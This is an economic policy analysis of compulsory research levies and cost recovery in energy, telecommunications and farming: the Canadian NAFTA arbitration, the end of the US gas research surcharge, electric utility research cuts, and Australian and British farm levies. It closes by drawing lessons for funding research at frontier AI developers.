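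The Board's control over the oilfields was enough to make the companies comply. The *Award* (2015) from ICSID, the World Bank body that administered the case, records that the two projects eventually spent everything they owed for 2004 to 2008, partly by counting research from later years. When they fell behind again, the Board required letters of credit, a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not. The companies argued that they might lose their authorisations if they refused. In TCU's account of unspent research money at Brazil's electricity companies, the regulator had no comparable guarantee.

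Mobil and Murphy brought a claim in 2007 under NAFTA, the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States. NAFTA allowed investors from one member country to seek compensation from another member's government before a panel of arbitrators. The companies estimated their past and future losses at about C$66 million.

They argued that the change was unfair because they had invested under different rules. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2012. It said that a government might breach NAFTA's minimum standard of treatment by breaking a clear and explicit promise made to attract the investment, but it found no promise that Canada would not introduce such guidelines. A company that wants protection from new duties therefore needs a written promise from the government.

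The companies won under a different rule, which barred governments from requiring foreign investors to buy or favour local goods and services. Canada argued that research was not a "service" and that the companies could do the work themselves. The tribunal disagreed on both points and found that the guidelines would in practice require local spending. Philippe Sands records in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion* that all three arbitrators agreed on this.

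The arbitrators disagreed about whether an exemption covered the guidelines. When NAFTA was negotiated, Canada had exempted the laws governing the offshore fields, along with later measures made under those laws and consistent with them. Two arbitrators held that the guidelines also had to be consistent with the benefits plans the Board had already approved, but were not. Sands concluded that the exemption applied and that Canada had not breached the treaty.

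The timing of the duty therefore mattered, but mainly because of how the majority read the exemption. If the original benefits plans had required the same percentage, Canada would have had a much stronger defence. The guidelines would probably not have broken the rule on local services if they had let companies do the research anywhere in the world, but the province would then have had less reason to want them.

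To calculate compensation, the arbitrators had to separate research the companies did because of the guidelines from research they would have done anyway. In one case, they accepted that a project was additional partly because competitors could use the results, which was unusual for the companies' ordinary research. They said some of the uncertainty would not have arisen if the companies had paid the required amount into a fund run by the Board.

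Canadian taxpayers were already paying part of the cost. Companies could subtract 32% of eligible research spending from their federal taxes, so C$10 million of research cost them C$6.8 million. The majority deducted this benefit from the compensation. Research spending could also reduce the royalties they paid to the province, but the majority did not deduct those savings because the province might later reject the claims or take the money back.

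The arbitrators were also cautious about money that the companies owed but had not yet spent. They awarded nothing for the shortfall at Terra Nova, because a large planned project was likely to eliminate it. For Hibernia, they awarded only a percentage of the shortfall, equal to the percentage of past research that had been extra. For example, if the shortfall had been C$30 million and 60% of past research had been extra, the companies would have received C$18 million in total.

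In February 2015, the tribunal awarded Mobil C$13.9 million and Murphy C$3.4 million, plus interest on most of the money. Each side paid its own legal costs, which came to US$8.2 million for the companies and C$5.4 million for Canada. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost, and paid in April 2016.

The dispute continued after the award because the Board kept applying the guidelines. Mobil filed another claim in January 2015. The Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page on that case shows that Mobil first sought just over C$20 million for 2012 to 2014 and later asked for damages until the projects close, which could be as late as 2047. The parties settled, and the tribunal recorded the agreement in February 2020. Bond Papers' *Settlement in ExxonMobil dispute #nlpoli* (2020), a post on a Newfoundland politics blog, gives the amount as C$35 million. The legal news service Mealey's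 (2020) reported about $26.3 million, roughly the same sum in US dollars.

The award and the settlement together came to about C$52 million, before interest and legal costs. The province still got its research, but the federal government had to compensate the foreign investors for part of the cost. In an auction, Canada could have paid for the same duty through lower bids and avoided more than a decade of litigation. Canadian companies could not have brought this claim against their own government, so a duty that looked the same for every operator cost the state more when the investor was American.

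## What happened to research funding when competition arrived?

US gas pipelines and electric utilities began to lose their protection from competition in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and shared research lost much of its funding in both industries. The surcharge that paid for gas research shrank and then ended. Electric utilities cut their research budgets before most of their customers could choose another supplier.

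Neither industry had a revenue-share research mandate in the strict sense. The gas surcharge was a fixed amount per unit of gas, and no federal law set the percentage of revenue that electric utilities had to spend on research. In both industries, regulators let companies recover research costs from customers, so their history is a better test of cost recovery than of a legal duty to fund research.

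### The Gas Research Institute's surcharge

The United States ran short of natural gas in the 1970s. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, wanted the industry to do more research on finding gas and using less of it. FERC's proposed rule *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that the regulator had found it hard to judge projects one at a time. FERC offered to approve whole programmes in advance if companies pooled their work. In 1976 the industry formed the Gas Research Institute (GRI), a non-profit that planned research and paid laboratories and universities to do it.

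From 1978 to 1992, GRI's member pipelines added the same surcharge to every unit of gas they carried. FERC expected gas consumers broadly to benefit, so it wanted to spread the cost as widely and evenly as possible. The surcharge came on top of the maximum price FERC allowed each pipeline to charge and left the pipeline's own revenue unchanged. In FERC's words, pipelines "simply acted as conduits" between their customers and GRI.

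Crow (1992), in *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*, put the surcharge at 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and GRI's budget for the year at $200 million. At that rate, a home that burned 80,000 cubic feet a year would have paid only about $1.20.

Even then, customers could challenge what they were paying for. A federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that FERC could charge them for research on furnaces and water heaters, because appliances that save gas help to keep prices down. In 1989 the same court found that FERC had not properly examined whether such research would, within a reasonable time, benefit the customers who paid for it, and told FERC to weigh the benefits to those existing customers.

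### How discounts undermined the surcharge

By the late 1980s many large customers could use a different pipeline or burn a different fuel, and they asked for discounts. A pipeline could charge less than FERC's maximum price, but it still owed GRI a fixed sum each year. When it gave a discount, its shareholders could end up paying for the research.

Suppose a pipeline may charge 40 cents per thousand cubic feet plus a 1.5-cent surcharge, and a customer can get its energy elsewhere for the equivalent of 38 cents. The pipeline has to match that price to keep the customer. The table compares the original rules with those FERC adopted in 1993 and those it proposed in 1997.

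| Cents per thousand cubic feet | Original rules | 1993 rules | 1997 proposal, rival sells oil | 1997 proposal, rival is an interstate pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 38 | 38 | 38 | 39.5 |
| GRI receives | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pipeline keeps | 36.5 | 38 | 36.5 | 38 |

Pipelines could leave GRI, although their customers could not refuse the surcharge. In 1991 FERC let United Gas Pipe Line drop the surcharge so that it could compete with intrastate pipelines that did not charge it. ANR Pipeline asked for the same treatment in early 1992. Both companies resigned from GRI, saying their stockholders were paying for research meant to benefit consumers. GRI feared other members would follow.

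The pipelines had other complaints besides competition. Ronald Kuehn, who chaired their trade association, told Crow that some of them also doubted whether GRI was spending its money efficiently. Crow added that some may have resented GRI's growing interest in gas production, which mattered more to producers than to pipelines. Pipelines had little reason to press these objections while their customers paid the whole bill.

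In 1993 FERC approved a settlement that allowed pipelines to discount the surcharge. A pipeline that lowered its price could take the reduction out of the surcharge first and send GRI only what remained. This protected the pipelines' shareholders, as the second column of the table shows, but GRI lost revenue whenever a customer negotiated a lower price.

The settlement also shifted more of the cost to captive customers, who had no other supplier and so got no discount. FERC acknowledged this but considered the result fair because every part of the industry benefited from the research. The appeals court upheld FERC's decision in 1994. Funding nevertheless became narrower and less stable, and by 1996 another pipeline, Koch Gateway, was trying to leave.

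### Hogan's argument and the "core" research charge

FERC held a public conference in March 1997 on how to fund gas research in the long run. William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board but spoke for himself, argued that voluntary funding would fail because of the free-rider problem. Each company benefits from the research whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason not to pay. If none pays, the research does not happen.

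Suppose that 20 companies share the benefits of research equally and that each dollar of research saves them $4 in total. A company that contributes a dollar gets back only 20 cents of the savings, so it keeps its money. If all 20 had to contribute a dollar, each would receive $4. More generally, if a dollar of research produces benefits of *B* shared equally among *n* companies, the research is worth doing when *B* is greater than 1, but a company acting alone will pay only if

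$$\frac{B}{n} > 1$$

Hogan concluded that only a compulsory charge would fund research with benefits spread as widely as GRI's. FERC agreed and in April 1997 proposed one for what it called core research, meaning work that mainly benefited gas consumers as a group and whose benefits no part of the industry could easily keep for itself. The charge would be non-bypassable, meaning that customers could not avoid it by switching supplier and pipelines could not discount it. It would apply to all gas on interstate pipelines, including pipelines outside GRI. Companies could still choose to fund non-core research, which benefited particular customers or parts of the industry.

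The proposal would have solved the problem of competition between interstate pipelines, because rivals would have had to add the same charge (see the last column of the table). It would not have helped a pipeline competing with oil or with an intrastate pipeline. In 1993, FERC had cited competition from energy sources without the surcharge as a reason for allowing discounts.

FERC also had to separate core research from the rest. GRI had identified about $90 million of work in environment, safety, basic research and similar areas, and estimated the non-core work at $45–70 million. Of GRI's twelve research divisions, FERC thought basic research and environment and safety would probably be core. It expected four others to be non-core: commercial uses, industrial uses, gas vehicles and power generation.

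The remaining six divisions, which included gas supply, pipelines and household appliances, did both kinds of work, so FERC would have had to sort their work project by project. A more efficient furnace, for example, saves households money and also helps gas companies win customers from electric heating. FERC asked GRI to draft the split, although GRI had an interest in counting as much as possible as core. A government would face a similar problem in separating AI safety research from capability research.

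Most speakers at the conference wanted GRI to continue but disagreed about who should pay. GRI's plan to charge local gas distributors had already drawn protests. The Fertilizer Institute, whose members use a great deal of gas, and Pennsylvania's consumer advocate were among the few that did not support GRI. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998), opposition to the permanent charge forced the parties to negotiate.

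### How the surcharge ended

In August 1997 GRI asked FERC to approve a plan from the pipelines' trade association that would make even core research depend on voluntary funding from 2003. FERC sent the parties to a settlement judge because much of the industry had not taken part in drafting the plan. They reached a broader agreement in January 1998, and FERC approved it in April. Under the agreement, the surcharge would fall over seven years and then stop.

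| Year | Industry funding, $ million | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 164 | Core and non-core |
| 1999 | 132 | Core and non-core |
| 2000 | 98 | Core and non-core |
| 2001 | Up to 70 | Core only |
| 2002–2004 | Up to 60 a year | Core only |
| 2005 onwards | No surcharge | Voluntary funding only |

These amounts add up to $644 million, though the Fertilizer Institute later gave the total recovered as $688 million. Pipelines could still discount the surcharge, and some East Coast distributors objected that their customers would pay it while customers elsewhere did not. FERC (1998) published notices from pipelines that were adding a box to their bills that customers could tick to contribute more.

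GRI merged with another research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. In July 2004, with the surcharge about to end, the institute asked FERC for a new one to raise $48 million a year for five years. It said it had tried hard to find other funding and still needed a stable source. FERC rejected the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) because the institute had inherited GRI's promise to stop using surcharge funding.

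By then FERC had also changed its mind about the need for compulsory funding. It noted that the organisation was already raising about $42 million a year by other means, including some $17 million from local distributors. That was far less than GRI's 1992 budget of $200 million, even before adjusting for inflation. But companies may have given less voluntarily while they were still paying the surcharge, so the figure may understate what they would give without it.

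FERC reasoned that it should not force an industry and its customers to pay for research meant to benefit them if they opposed the charge. Hogan's argument explains why a company that values the research would refuse to contribute voluntarily, but not why it would oppose a rule that made everyone pay. The opponents in 2004 included gas producers, large industrial users and the national association of state consumer advocates, which suggests that many of them did not think the research was worth its cost. Many also argued that they had already paid for seven years in return for a promise that the surcharge would end, so they may have opposed it partly to hold the other side to its bargain.

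### Electric utilities cut research early

Electric utilities had long been regulated monopolies, but Congress encouraged competition among power producers in 1992, and in 1996 FERC ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors. At least 17 states had plans to let customers choose a supplier by March 1998, when GAO, Congress's audit agency, gave the testimony published as *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998). Customers were only beginning to choose suppliers at that time.

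Utilities had already cut their research spending by about 33% between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million in 1995 prices. Managers told GAO that their companies were cutting costs wherever they could to prepare for competition. Managers at 38 of the 80 utilities GAO contacted in 1996 expected further cuts, and managers at two expected increases. Research was only about 0.3% of revenue in 1994, so cutting it could do little to lower the price of electricity.

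Utilities shifted their remaining research money from long projects that would help the whole industry to private projects that would pay off soon. Contributions to the Electric Power Research Institute, which ran most of their joint research, fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, though only 12 of the 80 companies left altogether. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, a 1998 article by Granger Morgan and Susan Tierney in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that gas and electric companies cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996 while spending more on developing products.

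Public funding also fell. The federal electricity research budget fell by about 30% between 1995 and 1998, mainly because Congress wanted to reduce spending overall. The large state programmes that GAO reviewed shrank by 30% between 1993 and 1996, in part because utilities contributed less to them.

### Competition or uncertainty?

Two explanations fit the timing of the utilities' cuts. Competition may have made it too costly to pay for research that helped rivals. Or utilities may have stopped investing because they did not know what the new rules would be, in which case research should have recovered once the rules were settled. *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005) compares states that reformed at different speeds to try to separate the two explanations.

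The economists used the accounts that about 190 investor-owned utilities filed with FERC from 1989 to 1997. Because utilities reported no research in 27% of cases, the economists first estimated what made a utility likely to do any. Large utilities with active state regulators were more likely to do research, while those that relied on hydroelectric power or had a merger pending were less likely. The economists then estimated how much the utilities that did research spent, correcting for the fact that these utilities were not a random sample.

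A simple comparison supported the view that reform had reduced research. After 1992, spending fell about 18% further at utilities in states that had at least begun to consider reform by 1996 than at utilities elsewhere, though the estimate is imprecise. Cohen and Sanyal then divided reform into several parts. Leaving out their other variables, the main result was

$$\ln R = 0.315\,D - 0.494\,P + 0.004\,C + \text{other factors}$$

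Here *R* is research spending and *D* is the stage of reform, from 0 for no activity to 3 for a law that lets customers choose their supplier. *P* is the estimated probability that the state would reach stage 3, and *C* is the percentage of customers eligible to choose. Because the equation uses the logarithm of spending, each coefficient corresponds to a percentage change. If nothing else changed, one more stage of reform would raise research spending by about 37%. Raising the probability of reaching stage 3 from zero to one would lower it by about 39%, and making another 10% of customers eligible would raise it by about 4%.

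Cohen and Sanyal concluded that uncertainty had probably caused much of the fall and that competition might later bring some research back. A utility that does not know which power plants it will own has good reason to postpone research on improving them. Once it has competitors, it may want better technology than they have. The economists did not expect spending to return to its old level, because no single company could capture the benefits of public-interest research.

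However, their data contain little evidence about actual competition. Among the states for which they list opening dates, only Rhode Island had let any customers choose a supplier before 1998, and the data stop in 1997. The measure of competition must therefore largely reflect choices that state laws had promised for later years. The estimated effect of *P* is also uncertain, since its standard error is more than half as large as the estimate.

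The same two economists reached a different conclusion when they extended the period to 2000. *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) found that competition reduced research. As in their earlier study, utilities cut research spending when they merely expected reform. Spending recovered once the shape of the new system became clear, but it fell again when states passed their laws. In total, spending fell by 78.6% after restructuring.

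The later result on competition deserves more weight because it covers years in which some customers could switch suppliers. How far research spending fell is less certain. In 2005 the economists left out the years after 1997 because large spenders such as Southern California Edison were selling their power plants and moving research to companies that did not report to FERC. If the later data have the same gap, some of the apparent fall is research that moved to such companies.

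Part of the disagreement may come from combining research that utilities did themselves with research they bought or shared. Cohen and Sanyal analyzed the two separately, according to *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2005). They found that in-house research fell during the uncertain period before competition and rose when competition arrived, while outside research did the opposite. This fits the idea that competitors stop paying for results their rivals can use. It fits less well with the experience of the Electric Power Research Institute, which lost much of its funding while utilities were still waiting for competition.

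Breaking up large utilities could also have reduced research, but only if large companies spend a higher percentage of their revenue on it. Results differ among the studies that Jamasb and Pollitt collected. Some from the 1970s found that a utility 1% larger spent about 1.5% more on research. On that estimate, splitting a utility into two equal halves would reduce total research by about 29%. Cohen and Sanyal's estimates were slightly below 1%, so a split would make almost no difference.

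Evidence from other countries points towards competition as the cause of the decline in research spending. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) cites a study of 70 electricity generators in 15 countries between 1990 and 2008, which found that opening the market lowered research spending. Creating a wholesale market, where generators compete to sell power, had the largest effect. Uncertainty about reform can explain a pause of a few years, but it is a weaker explanation for a decline that continued after the new markets opened.

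### Did utilities get more from the research they kept?

Competition may have removed some of the waste that full cost recovery allowed, so useful results may not have fallen as much as spending. Jamasb and Pollitt concluded in 2005 that research productivity appeared to have improved. They relied partly on an international study of large energy companies. In that study, utilities obtained slightly more patents despite spending less, and their equipment suppliers obtained considerably more.

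Patents are an imperfect measure of invention in this industry. Cohen and Sanyal note that US electric utilities did not patent their inventions under regulation, and that their joint research institute did not patent its own before 1990. A company that faces competitors has a new reason to patent ideas it would once have shared, so the number of patents can rise without any increase in invention. Patents also come some years after the research behind them, so some of the first patents under competition may have come from research funded by the larger budgets of the past.

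British data later made the improvement look temporary. The government broke up and privatised the electricity industry from 1990, and by 2000 the successor companies were patenting much less. In their 2015 paper, Jamasb and Pollitt found that these companies had essentially stopped producing patentable inventions. The collapse of nuclear research was part of the reason, but non-nuclear companies had stopped too.

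In 2005, Jamasb and Pollitt warned that a lasting cut in basic research could slow the development of radically new technology. Such a loss would not show up in a company's costs or patents for many years. GAO told Congress that the economic consequences of the cuts were unclear, because research can take years to produce results and no single measure captures them.

### Bell Laboratories

The Bell System, which provided most US telephone service until 1984, had something much closer to a revenue-share mandate. Its local operating companies paid their parent, AT&T, a percentage of their revenue under licence contracts, and part of the money supported Bell Laboratories. The companies had imposed this duty on themselves, but regulators let them recover the cost through telephone prices. Issues in Science and Technology describes the research as "quietly buried in the rates".

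A protected monopoly can afford a great laboratory, but its managers and regulators also have to want one. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor and contributed to radio astronomy, and Cohen and Sanyal note that AT&T was among the world's leading recipients of patents. Electric utilities could also charge their customers for research, but they never built anything comparable. In some years they spent as little as 0.2% of sales on research, while telecommunications and computer companies spent 8–10%.

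The break-up of 1984 separated the local companies from AT&T and ended these payments. AT&T kept Bell Laboratories but had to fund it from businesses that faced competition. The local companies set up a smaller joint laboratory called Bellcore. Bell Laboratories survived, but AT&T reorganised it, and by 1998 it no longer worked as it once had. Morgan and Tierney point out that Bell Laboratories' inventions had helped to undermine the telephone monopoly.

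Former monopolies in Europe changed much as US utilities did. Jamasb and Pollitt report a study of 17 telephone companies that lost their protection from competition. As competition approached and arrived, the companies' researchers published fewer scientific papers and obtained more patents. In the study's interpretation, competition had moved the companies towards work with a quicker return.

### Charging the part that stays a monopoly

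Even where customers can choose their electricity supplier, the wires remain a regulated monopoly, so a research charge on the wires reaches every customer.

Britain tried a version of this after its research had collapsed. From 2005 the energy regulator, Ofgem, let the companies that own local networks recover up to 90% of their innovation spending from customers, within a limit of 1% of turnover. Unlike a mandate, the scheme was optional and set a maximum rather than a minimum.

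Jamasb and Pollitt attribute the recovery of the network companies' research, from a very low level, directly to the regulator. A second fund, for large demonstration projects, offered another £64 million a year from 2010 to 2015, enough to raise spending well above its level before privatisation. Research at the main generating and transmission companies did not recover much. Foreign groups had bought many of the generators, which may also have reduced research in Britain, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of competition. It is still good evidence that companies will resume research when a regulator lets them recover most of the cost.

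The new money paid mainly for trials of equipment that manufacturers had already developed. The network companies had to pay 10% of the cost, which gave them some reason to choose projects carefully, but they did not start patenting again.

In the United States, some utility research managers and state officials suggested a similar charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid. Many of the managers disliked any new charge but told GAO that this one would be fairer than the existing system, in which some utilities and independent power producers paid nothing. Morgan and Tierney wanted to go further and require every electricity and gas supplier and every network company to invest in basic research. They calculated that 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 0.5% of the average price of electricity, would raise about $1 billion a year.

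California adopted a smaller charge when it opened its electricity market to competition. Customers paid it according to how much electricity they used, and it was meant to raise about $62 million a year for public-interest research. The law provided the money for only four years, after which the state would review the programme. According to Issues in Science and Technology, most of the money went to projects designed to produce results quickly, partly so that there would be some to show at the review.

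## Have competitive industries sustained research levies?

A research charge on electricity wires survives competition because the wires remain a monopoly. In farming, thousands of growers sell nearly identical crops without a monopoly or a regulator setting their prices, but Australian growers have paid compulsory research levies for decades. A levy can therefore work without a monopoly, though it may not last. British horticulture and potato growers voted to end theirs in 2021.

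### Australia's levy on grain

Australia has 15 rural research and development corporations, which the government and the farming, fishing and forestry industries fund jointly, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Research and development corporations*. Each industry chooses whether to join the levy system. An industry that joins sets its own rate and decides how to split the money between research, marketing, residue testing and defence against pests and diseases, according to AgriFutures Australia's *About Your Rice Levy*. Federal law makes the levy compulsory, so growers who disagree with their industry's decision still have to pay.

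The grain levy is about 1% of farm-gate value for most crops, according to Alsop (2025) in *Budget shows GRDC resources to surpass $1B*. Farm-gate value is what a crop is worth when it leaves the farm. The sale is a convenient point to collect the levy because growers have to sell their grain to earn anything from it, and each buyer deals with many farms and can deduct the levy from what it pays them.

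The government adds public money. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry describes its contribution as dollar-for-dollar matching up to a cap. For grain, the cap is 0.5% of the crop's average annual value over three years:

$$G = \min(L,\; 0.005\,\bar V)$$

Here *G* is the government's contribution, *L* is what growers pay and *V̄* is the average value. If growers produce A$20 billion of grain every year, they pay about A$200 million and the government adds A$100 million. A levy of 0.5% would attract the same public money. Growers pay about twice that rate, which suggests the bodies representing them think the extra research is worth its full cost.

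The grain corporation expected to have A$1.027 billion available in 2025–26. That figure includes reserves from earlier years, so a single year's levy is much smaller.

Australian growers cannot pass the levy on to customers, because much of their grain competes on world markets with grain from growers who pay no such levy. They expect to recover the cost through better seeds and methods. An industry can therefore sustain a levy without passing it on to customers if the companies that pay it expect to benefit.

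It is harder to show that growers do benefit. *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (Romer 1993) cites an estimate that public research on hybrid corn earned a return of about 40%, and reports that studies of research more generally found returns of 30–50%. But hybrid corn was a famous success. These figures also count the benefits to everyone, including people who buy food, so growers could lose money paying for research that has an excellent return to society.

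### Why British growers ended their levies

In Britain, the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB) collected compulsory levies from several farming sectors and spent the money on research, advice to farmers, market information and exports. The Press and Journal's *Horticulture growers demand immediate end to AHDB levy* reports that the horticulture levy raised about £7 million a year and that three growers in Lincolnshire triggered a ballot on its future.

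UK horticulture growers voted by 61% to abolish the AHDB levy, on a turnout of 69% (Nicolson, *UK horticulture growers vote to abolish levy for AHDB*). The result was less clear when counted by crop or by the amount of levy paid (Campbell-Gibbons, *Levy groups*). Growers of soft fruit, tree fruit and mushrooms wanted to keep the levy.

The potato industry voted a month later, and 66.4% wanted to end its levy. Agriland reports that the figure was 63.2% when votes were weighted by levy paid, so the result did not depend on small businesses outvoting large ones. Buyers paid a separate levy, and 82.1% of them voted against it, compared with 64.3% of growers.

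The most common complaint was poor value. AHDB's own chairman, Nicholas Saphir, concluded that a clear majority of the potato industry felt it was getting too little for its money (FarmingUK, *Growers reject continuation of AHDB's potato levy*). Ali Capper of the National Farmers' Union said that most growers saw no tangible benefit to their businesses (Fruitnet, *AHDB petitioners*). The campaigners also said that growers were under extraordinary pressure after severe flooding (Agriland, *Growers welcome 'No' vote on AHDB potato levy*). Growers who are short of cash have good reason to vote against research that will take years to pay off.

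Politicians gave similar explanations in the May 2022 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022). The minister, Rebecca Pow, said that a single levy system did not suit such different businesses. The opposition spokesman, Daniel Zeichner, said that AHDB had not listened closely enough to levy payers and had changed too slowly. AHDB had begun to reform before the ballots, but the pandemic delayed the work.

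The ballot decided whether every grower would pay the levy, so no grower could vote to stop paying while the others continued. Free riding therefore does not explain the votes. Most voters apparently thought the levy was not worth its cost even if every competitor paid.

Ending the levies put some shared services at risk. Potato growers had relied on AHDB to monitor blight and the aphids that spread plant viruses, and the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, took over both programmes as a stopgap. AHDB agreed to keep handling emergency pesticide approvals for horticulture until 2023, but growers' groups struggled to agree on who should take over. The government hoped that voluntary levies and groups of growers would pay for research instead. Zeichner worried that large producers would buy the services they needed and small ones would go without.

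The two industries had supplied about £13 million of AHDB's £57 million a year. Levies stayed compulsory for cereals, oilseeds, beef, sheep, pork and dairy, so AHDB kept more than three quarters of the income. Farmers in those industries also gained a vote on AHDB's priorities at least every five years.

### Romer's industry investment boards

British growers who disliked AHDB's research could only try to abolish the levy, because they could not move their money to another research body. Romer had proposed a way round this problem in 1993, in a plan for US industry that Congress did not adopt.

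Companies would first petition the secretary of commerce, who would hold a hearing to check that the industry had a genuine shared need. They would then vote on a levy of, for example, 1% of sales. If a large enough majority approved it, measured by sales, number of companies or a mix of the two, the levy would bind every company in the industry. Romer suggested a legal maximum of about 2% of sales.

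Each company would choose which of several investment boards received its money. A company with sales of $200 million would owe $2 million. It might give half to a board that funded university research and half to one that helped suppliers develop better machinery. If it liked neither, it could start a board of its own. The boards would be private non-profits, answerable to the companies that funded them, and could pay only for things the whole industry could use. If none of them did useful work, the companies could vote to end the levy.

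Romer's closest model was the marketing order, which lets US farmers impose a charge on their own industry. An order typically needs the support of two thirds of growers, or of growers who produce two thirds of the crop, and growers usually vote again every six years. About three quarters of these orders raised money for research, development and promotion. But each order has only one board, and Romer thought boards would work better if they had to compete for funds.

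The plan assumes that companies gain enough from research open to their rivals to vote for paying for it. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches doubted this, because competition might pass most of the benefit to customers. Farming shows how growers could even lose. Suppose that research raises every farm's yield by 10% at no extra cost and that growers plant the same area as before. If demand has a constant elasticity *ε*, the industry's revenue changes by a factor of

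$$1.1^{\,1-1/\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue falls by about 9%, because growers can sell the larger crop only at a much lower price. Growers who sell at a fixed world price would earn 10% more. Australia's grain exporters are close to that position, which may help explain why they still support their levy. British potato growers sell mainly at home and may have had less to gain. But potato buyers, who should benefit from cheaper potatoes, opposed the British levy even more strongly than growers did, so this can only be part of the explanation.

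Griliches also pointed out that companies could free-ride through their choice of board. In the earlier example, 20 companies share the benefits of research equally, and a dollar given to the most useful board saves them $4 in total, or 20 cents each. If another board's work is worth 30 cents to one company and almost nothing to the others, that company will send its dollar there. When all 20 do the same, each gets back 30 cents instead of the $4 it would get if they all gave to the most useful board. Romer's rule that boards must serve the whole industry would limit this behaviour, but someone would have to enforce it.

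Linda Cohen, who later studied utility research with Sanyal, thought the plan's main strength was that it was compulsory. She argued that voluntary cooperation on research works in monopolies and regulated industries but tends to break down under competition. Southern California Edison, one of the most innovative US utilities, had left the Electric Power Research Institute because it no longer wanted to share its technology. Romer's boards would reduce this problem by paying universities and suppliers to do the research, so no company would have to open its own laboratory to rivals.

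Romer found one voluntary organisation that came close to his plan. CableLabs collected 2 cents a month for each cable television subscriber from companies that served 85% of US subscribers. But most cable companies then served separate areas, so the contributors seldom competed.

Another economist, Michael Katz, warned that the government would have to do more than Romer expected, because it would need to decide which companies belonged to each industry. It would also have to keep the rate up to date. Romer suggested that chipmakers might pay 20 cents per million transistors, which would come to $40,000 for a chip with 200 billion transistors.

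### Brazilian generators and the 2025 amendment

Brazil's electricity generators did not vote for their research duty. Many of them compete to sell power, mainly in auctions, and have no regulated price through which to recover the cost. Until late 2025, Law 9,991, as published by the Câmara dos Deputados, exempted companies from its 1% duty if they generated power only from wind, solar, biomass, small hydroelectric plants or certain plants that produce both heat and power. Companies whose existing concessions contained no research clause had until 2006 to prepare.

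A generator that knows about the duty before an auction can raise its bid by about 1% to cover it, just as a regulator would raise a distributor's tariff. The generator recovers the levy only if it wins, however, and it may lose to a competitor that is exempt. According to Instituto Escolhas' *Custos e Benefícios das Fontes de Geração Elétrica* (2018), Brazil's auctions compare offers only by price or by expected cost to consumers, so exemptions can change who wins. Suppose a large hydroelectric plant and a wind farm compete for the same contract:

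| R$ per megawatt-hour | Cost before the levy | Bid if wind is exempt | Bid if both owe 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric plant | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| Wind farm | 199 | 199 | 201 |

The hydroelectric plant is cheaper to build and run, but it wins the contract only if both plants owe the levy. With the exemption, customers pay R$1 less, but the contract produces no research money and the country gets the more expensive plant. A government might still want the exemption to encourage wind power, as Brazil did, but the competitor that pays the levy bears part of that policy's cost.

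Instituto Escolhas calls the exemption a cross-subsidy between generators and argues that the 1% rate could fall if all of them paid. For example, if exempt companies earned 20% of the industry's revenue, a 0.8% rate on all companies would raise the same amount.

Brazil's energy planners assume that generators include the duty in their prices. *Parâmetros de Custos* (2024), from the state energy planning company EPE, includes the 1% in its estimates of what generators need to recover, and counts it again in the running costs of gas-fired plants. For one kind of plant that burns imported gas, those running costs are R$560 per megawatt-hour, of which the research duty can account for no more than about R$5.60. An earlier EPE report, *Estudos do Plano Decenal de Expansão de Energia 2030*, explains that including such charges puts different energy sources on an equal footing. Real bids may differ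 from these planning assumptions. A company that badly wants a contract may absorb some of the duty, and one that signed a long contract before it owed the duty may be unable to raise its price.

In November 2025, Brazil narrowed the exemption. Wind and solar photovoltaic projects that apply for authorisation from 1 January 2026 owe the same 1%, as TozziniFreire's *Principais alterações da reforma do setor elétrico* confirms. Plants authorised earlier remain exempt, as do new biomass and small hydroelectric plants.

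This change brings new wind and solar projects closer to equal terms with large hydroelectric and gas-fired plants. Developers of new projects know the rate before they bid, so the government avoided a dispute like Canada's over its offshore oilfields. But a new wind farm owes 1% of its revenue while an older one next door owes nothing. If both sell to the same customers, competition from the older plant may keep the new one from recovering the whole levy. This gap will shrink only as the older plants close.

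Generators are only a partial counterexample to the energy precedent. Many of them sell at unregulated prices, and the research duty has lasted anyway, but they still need the state's permission to operate and cannot move their plants.

### What AI developers would need

A levy on competing companies works best when every competitor pays. Brazil exempted wind farms from its levy, which gave them an advantage over hydroelectric plants. Even FERC's failed plan for a non-bypassable gas charge would have left pipelines competing with fuels that had no such charge.

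Frontier AI developers could largely meet this condition within one country. Few companies train frontier models, and a law can identify them by revenue or compute, as California's SB 53 does. Katz's problem would remain, because a company just below the threshold would owe nothing while competing with those above it. A national law might also miss foreign rivals.

A levy also has to be collected at a point that companies cannot avoid. Grain has to leave the farm to be sold, and a generator has to deliver its power to the grid to earn anything. AI developers have no equally clear collection point. Customer payments leave a record, but a sales levy would raise nothing from a developer's best model if the developer used it only for its own research.

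Companies are also more willing to pay if they can benefit without giving away trade secrets. Farmers can all plant a better variety of wheat without revealing much about their own businesses. AI developers are unlikely to share capability research this way, because a better training method is one of the main advantages a developer can have over its rivals.

Safety findings may be easier to share. If one developer finds a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users, rivals can use it without learning how to build a more powerful model. The developer also benefits if its rivals use the test, since an accident at one of them could harm everyone. Competition does not pass this benefit on to customers through lower prices, so Griliches's first objection is weaker here than in farming.

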